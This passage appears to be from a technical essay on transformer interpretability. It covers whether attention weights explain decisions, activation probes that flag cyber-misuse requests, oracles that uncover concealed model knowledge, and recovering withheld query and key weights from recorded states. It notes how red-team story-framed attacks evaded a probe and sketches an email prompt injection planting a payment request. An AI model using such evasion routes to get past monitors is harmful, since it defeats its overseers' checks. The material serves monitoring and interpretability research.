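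Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. The models succeeded, though their attention weights were less extreme than the substitutes Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also froze attention at equal weights for every word, which lowered the classifier's F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that for tasks like this, where equal weights do almost as well, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it."

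In their last test, they gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, and the adversarial weights had lost much of it, although they did just as well on anemia, one of the four tasks.

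The exchange settled that a map of attention weights is not the only correct account of a classifier's decision, but nobody showed that the weights are arbitrary. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, whether the weights count as an explanation depends on whether we want a plausible story or a faithful one. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes only that researchers must be extremely careful with attention patterns.

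### How much of this applies to language models

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the problem, because it mixes the words together before attention is applied. Serrano and Smith found support for this. When each hidden state could draw only on a few neighboring words, it took far fewer removals to change the decision, and fewer still with no mixing at all.

This applies even more to transformers. After one layer, a token's state can contain material from any earlier token, and dozens of layers follow. An attention weight on position 12 in layer 20 applies to the state at that position, which may have little to do with the word there. Luger and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a head attended to an "a" whose state was full of Zambian features.

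The experiments with substitute weights are weaker evidence. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two answers, and changing the attention pattern in an early layer changes the states that every later head reads. Even in 2019, the effect was smaller on harder tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that randomly shuffling the weights did much more damage when the model had to answer questions about news stories. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith tested transformers. Whether a single transformer run allows more than one attention pattern is a separate mathematical question.

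The 2019 papers examined how much a word mattered to the model's answer, but researchers who trace circuits also want to know where a head read from, and the attention weight is by definition part of that information.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

The other common complaint, about large weights on tiny vectors, has a simple remedy. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

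$$\|A_{ij}\,W x_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|W x_j\|$$

Suppose a head attends to two tokens.

| Token | Attention weight | $W x_j$ | Length of $W x_j$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.2 | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.0 |

The first token receives four times as much attention weight as the second, but the second contributes most of the head's output. That output is $(0.24, 0.32) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.04, 0.92)$, where the vector added by the second token is two and a half times as long as the one added by the first.

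Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to a special separator token, but these tokens contributed little when measured by vector length. The weight on the separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to receive less from it per unit of attention. For ordinary words the correlation was about zero (−0.06), and in an average head the lengths varied by only about 22% around their mean. The correction therefore matters a great deal for a few special tokens and much less for the rest.

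They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words through the value vectors. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so attention patterns alone would not have revealed this effect.

Length is still a crude measure. If two tokens add $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, each contribution has length 1, but the two cancel. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later component reads. The head loadings of Kamath and colleagues address this second problem by measuring the contribution along a particular target feature's direction.

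The correction also requires $\|W x_j\|$, and therefore either the value vectors or the OV map. An observer who has attention patterns but not the model's weights has neither, so they can't correct for large attention weights on tiny vectors, even though they are the most exposed to this problem. The length of the residual state is no substitute, because normalisation removes it and $W$ stretches some directions much more than others.

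### Misuse probes

Researchers can often do without attention patterns entirely when they want to know what the model has represented or whether a user is asking for something harmful. Some of the best evidence for this comes from systems in commercial use.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes take the states of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a single middle layer. The simplest is linear. It takes the dot product of each token's state with one learned vector and averages the results over the prompt. An attention-pooling probe learns how much each token should count:

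$$f = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,\big(v_h^\top y_j\big)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the state at position $j$ after a small neural network has processed it, and $q_h$ and $v_h$ are vectors that the probe learns. The probe computes its own weights from the states, so despite the name it requires no attention patterns from Gemini.

Both designs break down on very long prompts because averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the same requests from the text.

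| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Long-prompt attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.3% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Preferred windowed probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

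The error measure in the last column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The preferred probe comes close to the language model on this measure at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars. The results informed misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The red-team column is much less encouraging, because the preferred probe missed more than four in ten requests that an attacker had disguised as part of a story.

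Alfano, Stein and colleagues report better results with a recurrent probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The probe has about 350,000 parameters, takes states from several layers of Reflection AI's Beam model, and updates a small memory at every token, so its score can depend on earlier messages. Alfano and colleagues trained it on over a million labelled pieces of agents' sessions. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The comparison probably favors the probe, because it was trained on the same kind of labels used in the test. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

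A probe like this detects whether the conversation has become harmful and roughly at which token, but not which earlier passage made it harmful. This limitation may not matter for deciding whether to block a reply.

### Describing states in words

Probes test for properties chosen in advance. Newer methods translate states into ordinary language, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the main ones produce their text from the activation alone.

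Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's states. They insert a state $v$ into the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token after an early layer, scaled to match the state $h$ already there:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text is positive. The oracles trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the ones whose states they received.

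Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some of these models would give hints about a word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The earlier methods also worked from states. The best one for these two tasks was the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which words it favours. On a third task, where the concealed information was the user's gender, the oracle beat the best earlier method, sparse autoencoders. On one of the three tasks, however, clever prompting of the model did better than the oracle.

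*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains states without asking questions about them. One language model turns a state into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, scoring descriptions higher when they allow a better reconstruction. Anthropic has used the method when testing new models before release.

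It is hard to tell how much these descriptions reveal beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and then answer from that text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that the descriptions reveal more than that text. It tested Qwen3-8B on questions such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own states than from the essay. A describer might still rebuild the text and be better at guessing from it, but the model's states contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

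*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a description can pick out the right state without correctly describing what the state encodes. Suppose a description reads "the model believes it is being tested". We can show that it picks out the right state by rebuilding the state from these words, or by changing the state and watching the behaviour change. But a state that merely encoded "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks.

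Overwriting states also helps test whether the model uses the information in them. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Gemma-3-4B-it, the state or country was readable at both the city and the answer position, so a probe would have found it in both places. Swapping it for another at the city could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the same tests showed that the model did not use it at the answer position.

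### The correction to the indirect-object circuit

The best argument that attention patterns can mislead even careful circuit researchers comes from one of the most studied circuits. When a sentence starts with John and Mary going to the store and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In the original account, some heads detect that "John" is repeated and write this, along with a signal about position, at the second "John". Other heads carry both to the end of the sentence, where they steer a last group of heads away from "John" and towards "Mary". The original account left unclear what the position signal encoded.

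In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers and found three features in layer 5 that mattered most. These features track whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". Absolute position and the distance between the two mentions mattered little.

The researchers checked this without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts changed all the names and added filler at the start and between the two mentions, the model kept about 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against a run with those outputs set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%.

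The attention patterns would have been little help here, because the head that wrote most of the signal attends the same way in both cases but writes something different in each. Anyone looking at its pattern would have described it as an ordinary induction head.

This doesn't quite count as a success for state-only access, because the autoencoders worked on the output of attention before it joined the residual stream. An observer with only the states can't separate that output from the feed-forward update. An autoencoder trained on states at layer boundaries might well find an "and" feature too, and autoencoders trained on residual states did find features for names that follow "and" in layer 9. But it would be much harder to show from the states that attention in layer 5 had written the signal. The follow-up work on how later heads use the signal also required those heads' QK maps.

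### The circuit analysts' reply

Researchers who trace circuits can accept nearly all of this and still object that it answers a different question. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a long catalogue of what neural networks represent, but Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) explain that most methods follow how a token's representation changes through the layers, whereas attention patterns show how the model combines the residual streams of different tokens.

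Suppose an assistant is summarising an email for a user, and a probe finds a strong feature for "send a payment" in the residual state just before the assistant acts. The feature could look the same whether the user asked for a payment or an attacker planted the instruction in the email. A misuse probe trained on enough labelled examples might learn to distinguish the two cases using other features in the state, but only if the state also encodes where the request came from.

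Someone who can overwrite states can also replace those at the email and see whether the payment feature disappears. This can establish which position mattered without any attention weights, but it doesn't identify which head carried the information or why that head attended to that position. MicroLens is built around reading and editing residual states, but to trace a state back to its sources, it records every head's attention weights and multiplies them by the lengths of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do.

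## Whether one forward pass determines the attention pattern

In a fixed model, the residual states determine the attention patterns, and even a single state may be enough. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in essentially any trained language model of the usual design, different prompts give different states at the last token. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two identical states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. The last state therefore determines the text, and the text and the weights together determine every attention pattern.

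Without $W_Q$ and $W_K$, an observer with one prompt can only narrow the attention pattern down to those compatible with the states. If only one is compatible, the pattern is identifiable and the observer can reconstruct it. The number of compatible patterns depends on what else the observer knows, so we start with an observer who knows a lot.

### A head with three values

Suppose the observer sees one head's output on its own and knows every token's value vector. For simplicity, let the value vectors be one-dimensional, with values 0, 1 and 2 for the three tokens.

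If the head outputs 1, it may have attended only to the middle token, with the pattern $(0, 1, 0)$. But $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ also give 1, as does every other pattern of the form $(t,\ 1-2t,\ t)$ with $t$ from 0 to ½. An output of 2 fits only $(0, 0, 1)$, because weight on either of the other tokens would lower the average.

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a real head can only get close to the extreme values. Outputs near an extreme still narrow things down a lot:

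| Output | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same approach works for real value vectors. The observer solves an easy linear program to find the smallest and largest values of each weight that are consistent with the output.

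Which of these patterns the head used makes no difference to the rest of that forward pass. But suppose an edit to the prompt changes the middle token's value from 1 to 5 and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A head with the pattern $(0,1,0)$ now outputs 5, while a head with the pattern $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ still outputs 1. To predict the head's output on a different prompt, we need to know which pattern it used.

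### The 65-token limit

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out the general case. Take one row of a pattern, with $n$ visible tokens and so $n$ unknown weights. A change $\delta$ to the row makes no difference to the output if

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, W x_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the row's sum at one. The vectors $W x_j$ all lie in a space of $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so the first condition amounts to at most $d_{\text{head}}$ equations. That leaves at least $n - d_{\text{head}} - 1$ independent directions in which the row can change. These directions span the null space of the matrix whose columns are the value vectors, each with an extra coordinate of 1. Every softmax weight is positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps the row valid. Infinitely many rows therefore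 fit the same output when more than $d_{\text{head}} + 1$ tokens are visible, which is more than 65 tokens for the common head size of 64.

The size of the allowed step depends on the row, because the step ends where some weight reaches zero. In a row with 0.99 on one token, nearly every direction reduces a weight that is already near zero. Brunner and colleagues note that such rows allow very little variation. This matches the table, where an output of 1.9 allows much less variation than an output of 1.

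In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the limit applies to each row of the attention pattern separately. In a long prompt, the first 65 rows are recoverable if the value vectors are affinely independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one, but later rows are not recoverable. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the recovery takes one line with two tokens. If the values are 0 and 2 and the output is 1.5, the second token must have a weight of 0.75.

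An observer who sees only the sum of a layer's heads faces the same limit, at least in GPT-2 small, where each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768 dimensions. For one query position there are $12n$ unknown weights. The attention update gives 768 equations and the rows' sums give 12 more, so the weights can have a unique solution only if $12n \le 780$, which again gives $n \le 65$. Because $12 \times 64 = 768$, the heads' output matrices form a square matrix when placed side by side. If that matrix is invertible, the observer can recover each head's output from the sum, so adding the heads together loses no information. The limit would be lower in a model whose heads have more dimensions in total than the residual stream. The multi-head algorithm in *Finite Probes Suffice* uses inputs of up to $1 + d/H$ tokens, where $H$ is the number of heads, which is also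 65 for these sizes.

### Effective attention

To handle the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues also suggest removing the part of each attention row that the value vectors cancel out. They call the rest effective attention. In the three-value head, every pattern that outputs 1 has the same effective attention, $(0, 0.2, 0.4)$. An observer can compute this from the output and the values without the pattern.

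In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) sorted BERT's raw and effective patterns by shape on five tasks, with texts of up to 128 tokens, and found that the choice between the two can change how common a shape appears to be. On one question-answering task, vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to separator tokens, made up 27.9% of the raw patterns but 5.1% of the effective ones. On a sentiment task, they made up 17.6% of the raw patterns and 14.6% of the effective ones.

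Effective attention does not reconstruct the head's actual attention pattern, though. Its weights sum to 0.6 in the example, and in other cases some are negative. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a version whose rows sum to one and argue that its weights are never negative. The three-value head is a counterexample, since their projection turns its pattern $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ into roughly $(0.82, 0.33, -0.15)$.

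### Whether the softmax could have produced the alternatives

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that Brunner and colleagues count patterns the head could not have produced. A head's table of scores, like its QK map, has a rank of at most $d_{\text{head}}$. The head could produce an alternative pattern only if the pattern's logarithms, plus some constant for each row, form a table whose rank is within that limit.

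Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that the usual head size limits what a head can express. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, summarises their theorem as saying that a head needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens to produce every pattern. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that a low-rank head can't use the plain dot product of two states as its score.

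To test the objection, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier with 64-dimensional heads on film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 random alternative patterns that gave the same output as the original. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because each needed a score table of too high a rank. But this is weak evidence that the original pattern was unique. They changed each row independently and at random, which nearly always gives a table of high rank, so low-rank alternatives could exist that the search missed.

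Counting free parameters suggests that they do. Ignoring row constants, score tables of rank $d_h$ (short for $d_{\text{head}}$) for $n$ tokens have $d_h(2n - d_h - 1)$ free parameters. The outputs impose $n d_h$ equations, which leaves $d_h(n - d_h - 1)$ free directions, compared with $n(n - d_h - 1)$ without the rank limit. For a 128-token review with $d_h = 64$, the rank limit only halves the number of free directions, from 8,064 to 4,032.

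A head's limited rank may not rule out any attention patterns in a language model on short texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied a head that sees the whole text at once, but tokens in a language model can't attend to later ones. This masking removes half the score table from the softmax, and the removed entries can take whatever values keep the rank low. A 64-dimensional head can then produce almost any pattern on up to 128 tokens. The first 64 tokens can have keys along 64 separate axes, so each query can set its scores on them freely. Each later token's key has 64 free numbers and has to match at most 64 scores, one for itself and one for each token after it. The QK map can supply these queries and keys as long as the states are linearly independent, which they can be in GPT-2 small for up to 768 tokens. This also holds with rotary encoding, because the queries and keys can absorb the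 known rotations.

A very long prompt, however, could determine the attention pattern uniquely, because a single QK map has to fit every row. In GPT-2 small, the map has roughly $2 \times 768 \times 64$ free parameters and each token supplies about 64 equations, so by this count the pattern could become unique at around 1,500 tokens. GPT-2 accepts only 1,024, but many current models accept far more tokens than the same calculation requires for them. One long prompt then constrains the map as many short ones would, and learning the withheld weights from many recorded prompts relies on the same idea.

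Sparsity also narrows the possibilities, if the observer can justifiably assume it. Suppose a 64-dimensional head gives all its weight to at most 32 tokens. Two different patterns of this kind involve at most 64 tokens in total, which is within the limit of 65, so they can't give the same output if the value vectors are in general position. Softmax gives at least a little weight to every token the head can attend to, so this is only an approximation for a real head. Nobody seems to have measured how much non-negativity, sparsity and the rank limit together narrow the possible patterns in a working language model. The random search by Bhardwaj and colleagues comes closest, but it tested only one of the three.

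### Without the value vectors

The results above assume that the value vectors are known. An observer who has the head's output and the residual-stream states but not the OV map cannot even bound the attention weights.

Take two tokens, where the head outputs 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value is 0. At the second token, the output is the second weight times the second value. A weight of 0.5 and a value of 2 give the right answer, and so do a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. Each further row adds one new value, so the observer can pick any positive weights they like and solve for the value that makes the output come out right:

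$$v_i = \frac{o_i - \sum_{j<i} A_{ij} v_j}{A_{ii}}$$

If the states are linearly independent, then for every causal pattern with positive weights, some OV map produces the prompt's outputs, so the outputs alone don't determine the pattern. *Finite Probes Suffice* avoids this problem by using single-token inputs, where the only possible weight is 1 and the output is therefore the value. An ordinary prompt gives one such reading, at its first position.

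Without the OV maps, the observer also can't separate the sum over heads into each head's contribution. One head may have written the whole attention update while the other 11 wrote nothing, and a head that writes nothing leaves no evidence of where it attended. Even unlimited access to outputs doesn't determine what each head contributes. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that heads with identical score maps can exchange value vectors without changing their sum.

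Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* that querying a model cannot reveal $W_Q$ and $W_K$ individually, because a change to one can cancel an invertible change to the other. The original and changed matrices give the same attention scores, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the attention pattern.

### States at layer boundaries

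At a layer boundary, the attention and feed-forward updates are already mixed. Zheng and colleagues call this the main difficulty in extracting a block's weights from its outputs.

An observer who has the feed-forward weights can try to solve for the state after attention, which in GPT-2 small means solving 768 equations in 768 unknowns. These equations may have more than one solution. If they have only one and the observer also has the OV maps, the 65-token limit applies again. So a developer who withholds only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ may still reveal every head's pattern on short prompts.

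If the feed-forward weights are missing too, we can't even tell from one prompt whether attention did anything. GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks have 3,072 hidden units, and a prompt has at most 1,024 positions. For each coordinate of the update, the block's second matrix therefore has 3,072 adjustable weights and at most 1,024 equations to satisfy. As long as the incoming states are all different, a block that wide can generally reproduce every update on its own, with the attention heads writing nothing. Such a layer is implausible, and enough further prompts would rule it out.

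Rotary position encoding acts only on queries and keys, so it doesn't change the number of value equations. But a model that relies on it adds no position vector to the first residual state, so two copies of "the" enter the first layer with identical states and identical value vectors. Even an observer who knows every value vector can recover only the sum of the weights on the two copies, however short the prompt is.

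The feed-forward block gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so if the two copies of "the" leave the first layer with different states, attention must have brought in something from the surrounding text. An observer with only the states can conclude this much, but can't tell which head brought it in or from which token.

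## Whether withheld query and key weights can be learned from many recorded states

A head's attention pattern changes with every prompt, but its QK map, a matrix $M$, stays the same. The states recorded from one prompt are usually consistent with many patterns. A second prompt adds unknown attention weights, but the same $M$ has to account for both prompts, and each further prompt rules out more candidates for $M$. If only one candidate remains, the observer can compute the head's pattern on any text from the states, just as the developer can. On this view, withholding $W_Q$ and $W_K$ delays an observer who can collect enough data but doesn't stop them.

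In 2026, researchers proved that this works for simplified attention layers. For a single head, we can carry out the procedure by hand.

### Recovering one head from three inputs

When the states have two dimensions, the single-head algorithm in *Finite Probes Suffice* takes only three inputs. We assume every token can attend to every other, and we fold the factor $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ into $M$.

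The observer first feeds in the token $(1,0)$ on its own. A lone token gets an attention weight of 1, so the output is the OV map $W$ times the token, say $(2,0)$. The token $(0,1)$ on its own gives $(2,4)$. These two outputs are the columns of $W$.

Next comes one input of three tokens, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The observer now knows their values, which are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,4)$. If the head outputs $(1.5, 1)$ at the second token, the weights $a_1, a_2, a_3$ in that row satisfy

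$$2a_2 + 2a_3 = 1.5, \qquad 4a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1$$

so they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the output at the third token is $(1.75, 2)$, the same equations give 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5.

The last step uses ratios of weights. The token $(0,0)$ always gets a score of zero, so the logarithm of any other weight divided by the weight on $(0,0)$ is that other token's score. Because the remaining tokens are unit vectors, each score is one entry of $M$:

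$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} & \ln\frac{0.25}{0.25} \\[4pt] \ln\frac{0.375}{0.125} & \ln\frac{0.5}{0.125} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.69 & 0 \\ 1.10 & 1.39 \end{pmatrix}$$

From here on, the observer doesn't need the head's outputs. If a token with the state $(1,1)$ attends to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and itself, the scores are 1.79, 1.39 and 3.18, and the attention weights are 0.176, 0.118 and 0.706.

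In $d$ dimensions, the procedure takes $d$ one-token inputs and one input of $d+1$ tokens. A language model would need more inputs, because only the last token can attend to all the others. The procedure also requires a full-rank OV map, but a real head's OV map has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so the observer would have to replace the long input with several shorter ones.

### Several heads and layers

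When a layer has several heads, one-token inputs reveal only the sum of their OV maps. *Finite Probes Suffice* proves that an observer can still recover a whole stack of attention layers from

$$d(2h+1) + 1$$

inputs, where $h$ is the largest number of heads in any layer, as long as the states after every layer are visible. The lengths of the inputs follow a fixed schedule, but otherwise almost any real-valued vectors will do, and the same inputs work for almost every setting of the weights. In the proof for layers with several heads, the first $d(2h+1)$ inputs cut the candidates for each layer down to a list that is at most countably infinite, and one more input of three tokens eliminates every wrong candidate on it.

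With GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, the formula gives 19,201 inputs of at most 65 tokens. For observers who see only the final output, another theorem in the paper guarantees that one more input than twice the number of free parameters is enough, which is about 54 million inputs for 12 such layers. Fewer inputs may be enough in both cases. The number is much smaller with intermediate states because they give the observer both the input and the output of each layer, so each layer becomes a separate, smaller problem.

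The researchers tested this on a randomly initialised network with two layers, two heads per layer and a width of 4. With all the states, they reconstructed the network almost exactly from nine inputs, fewer than the 21 in the theorem. With only the final outputs, they needed about 31 inputs.

The theorem guarantees that only one answer fits but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it. The accompanying algorithm requires finding weights that reproduce each layer's recorded outputs exactly. In practice, the researchers minimised the squared error, and they note that this search isn't guaranteed to find the right answer.

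### When the observer sees only one number

Other researchers studied an observer with much less information, who sees only one number computed from the last token's output. The OV map then reduces to a vector $v$, and a token $x$ has the value $x^\top v$.

For a single head, Bhattamishra and colleagues use one-token inputs to find $v$ and then inputs of two tokens, $q+u$ followed by $q$. The two scores differ by $q^\top M u$, so the output is

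$$y = q^\top v + \sigma(q^\top M u)\; u^\top v$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the softmax over two tokens. The observer knows everything here except $\sigma(q^\top M u)$, and inverting $\sigma$ gives one linear equation for $M$. About $d^2$ queries supply enough equations. If $M$ has a low rank $r$, a number proportional to $rd$ is enough. The method works unless $v$ is zero, in which case the head always outputs zero and nobody can tell where it attends.

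With several heads, the number is a sum over all of them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by repeating a token. They follow $q+u$ with $m$ copies of $q$ and subtract the output for $q$ alone, which leaves

$$R(m) = \sum_h \frac{c_h\, r_h}{m + r_h}, \qquad r_h = e^{q^\top M_h u}, \qquad c_h = u^\top v_h$$

Each extra copy dilutes the attention on $q+u$, but by a different amount in each head. Suppose there are two heads, with $r = 2$ and $r = 4$ and both $c_h = 1$. For one to four copies, the responses are 1.467, 1.167, 0.971 and 0.833. The only fraction of the right form that fits all four is

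$$R(m) = \frac{6m + 16}{m^2 + 6m + 8} = \frac{6m+16}{(m+2)(m+4)}$$

The factors of the denominator give $r = 2$ and $r = 4$, and their natural logarithms, 0.69 and 1.39, are the two heads' values of $q^\top M_h u$.

This produces an unlabelled list of scores for each choice of $u$ and $q$, so the observer still has to work out which scores belong to the same head. To match them, Kim and Kim add queries that use sums of the chosen vectors. A head's score for $u_1 + u_2$ is the sum of its scores for $u_1$ and $u_2$, and scores from different heads almost never add up this way. With $H$ heads, the whole procedure takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries of at most $2H+1$ tokens. For a layer the size of one in GPT-2 small, that is about 28 million queries.

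The method is exact in theory but extremely sensitive to rounding. Kim and Kim tested it on randomly generated heads, counting a run as successful if it found every head with an error below 0.01. They did their own calculations at high precision and varied only the precision of the responses. Double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, was far from sufficient for four heads.

| Precision of the responses | Width $d$ | Heads | Successful runs |
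|---|---|---|---|
| 180 digits | 128 | 8 | 100 of 100 |
| Double | 3 | 2 | 99 of 100 |
| Double | 3 | 4 | 1 of 100 |
| Double | 3 | 8 | 0 of 100 |
| Double | 8 | 4 | 0 of 100 |

A single head with $r = 2.92$ and $c = 1.97$ gives the same four responses as the two-head example to two decimal places. Each additional head adds another smooth curve to the sum, so separating the curves requires more digits of precision. In a further test with small errors added to the responses, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the added errors, but the ratio varied between runs by more than eight orders of magnitude.

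### How far the proofs apply to real models

These failures don't directly apply to an observer who sees whole states. Given the OV maps, that observer can usually separate the heads' outputs from their sum. If the output is a single number, the heads all write along the same line and can be separated only by the shapes of their curves. Full states also provide $d$ numbers at every position instead of one per input.

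The observer still has to find the OV maps, and one-token inputs don't separate them. It isn't clear how much numerical precision finding them requires. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If a coordinate of a stored state is in that range, the observer sees a layer's update to it only in steps of 0.5.

*Finite Probes Suffice* leaves out feed-forward blocks, normalisation, causal masks and residual connections. Residual connections are the easiest of these to handle, because an observer who sees the states before and after a layer can subtract the first from the second. Normalisation restricts the inputs to vectors of a fixed length, but the observer can account for it by applying the same normalisation to the recorded states before setting up the equations.

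The need to choose real-valued inputs is less of an obstacle when state-only access includes permission to overwrite states, as it sometimes does. Overwriting every state at a layer boundary amounts to choosing the next layer's input. Someone who can only type text, by contrast, is limited to the vectors in the model's token table.

That leaves the feed-forward block. Bhattamishra and colleagues found a neat way to remove it from a one-layer model, and Kim and Kim extended it to several heads. They run the model on an input $X$ and then on $-X$. Reversing the sign of every token leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because

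$$(-x_i)^\top M (-x_j) = x_i^\top M x_j$$

but it reverses the attention output $z$. The feed-forward block in their model uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$. Subtracting the second run from the first therefore leaves a linear function of $z$, as if the block weren't there. Unfortunately, this works only if the block has no bias terms, and GPT-2's blocks have them. Many newer models multiply two functions of the state together inside the block, and then the subtraction doesn't leave a linear function either.

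### Learning from recorded text

An observer who has only recordings of ordinary prompts can't use these specially designed inputs, and the theory for this case is much weaker. *Provably Learning a Multi-Head Attention Layer* (Chen and Li, 2025) assumes random inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. According to Kim and Kim, the learner sees the layer's full output and learns to predict new outputs approximately, in time $(dN)^{O(H^3)}$ for inputs of $N$ tokens. The cube of the number of heads is 8 for two heads but 1,728 for twelve, so the guarantee is useless at the scale of a language model. Approximate prediction is also a weaker result than recovering the maps. Another group found a polynomial-time learning algorithm for a different kind of attention that has no softmax.

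A guarantee this weak doesn't mean that the task is hopeless in practice. The obvious approach is to build a surrogate layer with the same architecture as the original and train it to turn each recorded input state into the recorded output state:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{prompts}} \sum_i \big\| F_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_i) - x_i^{\text{out}} \big\|^2$$

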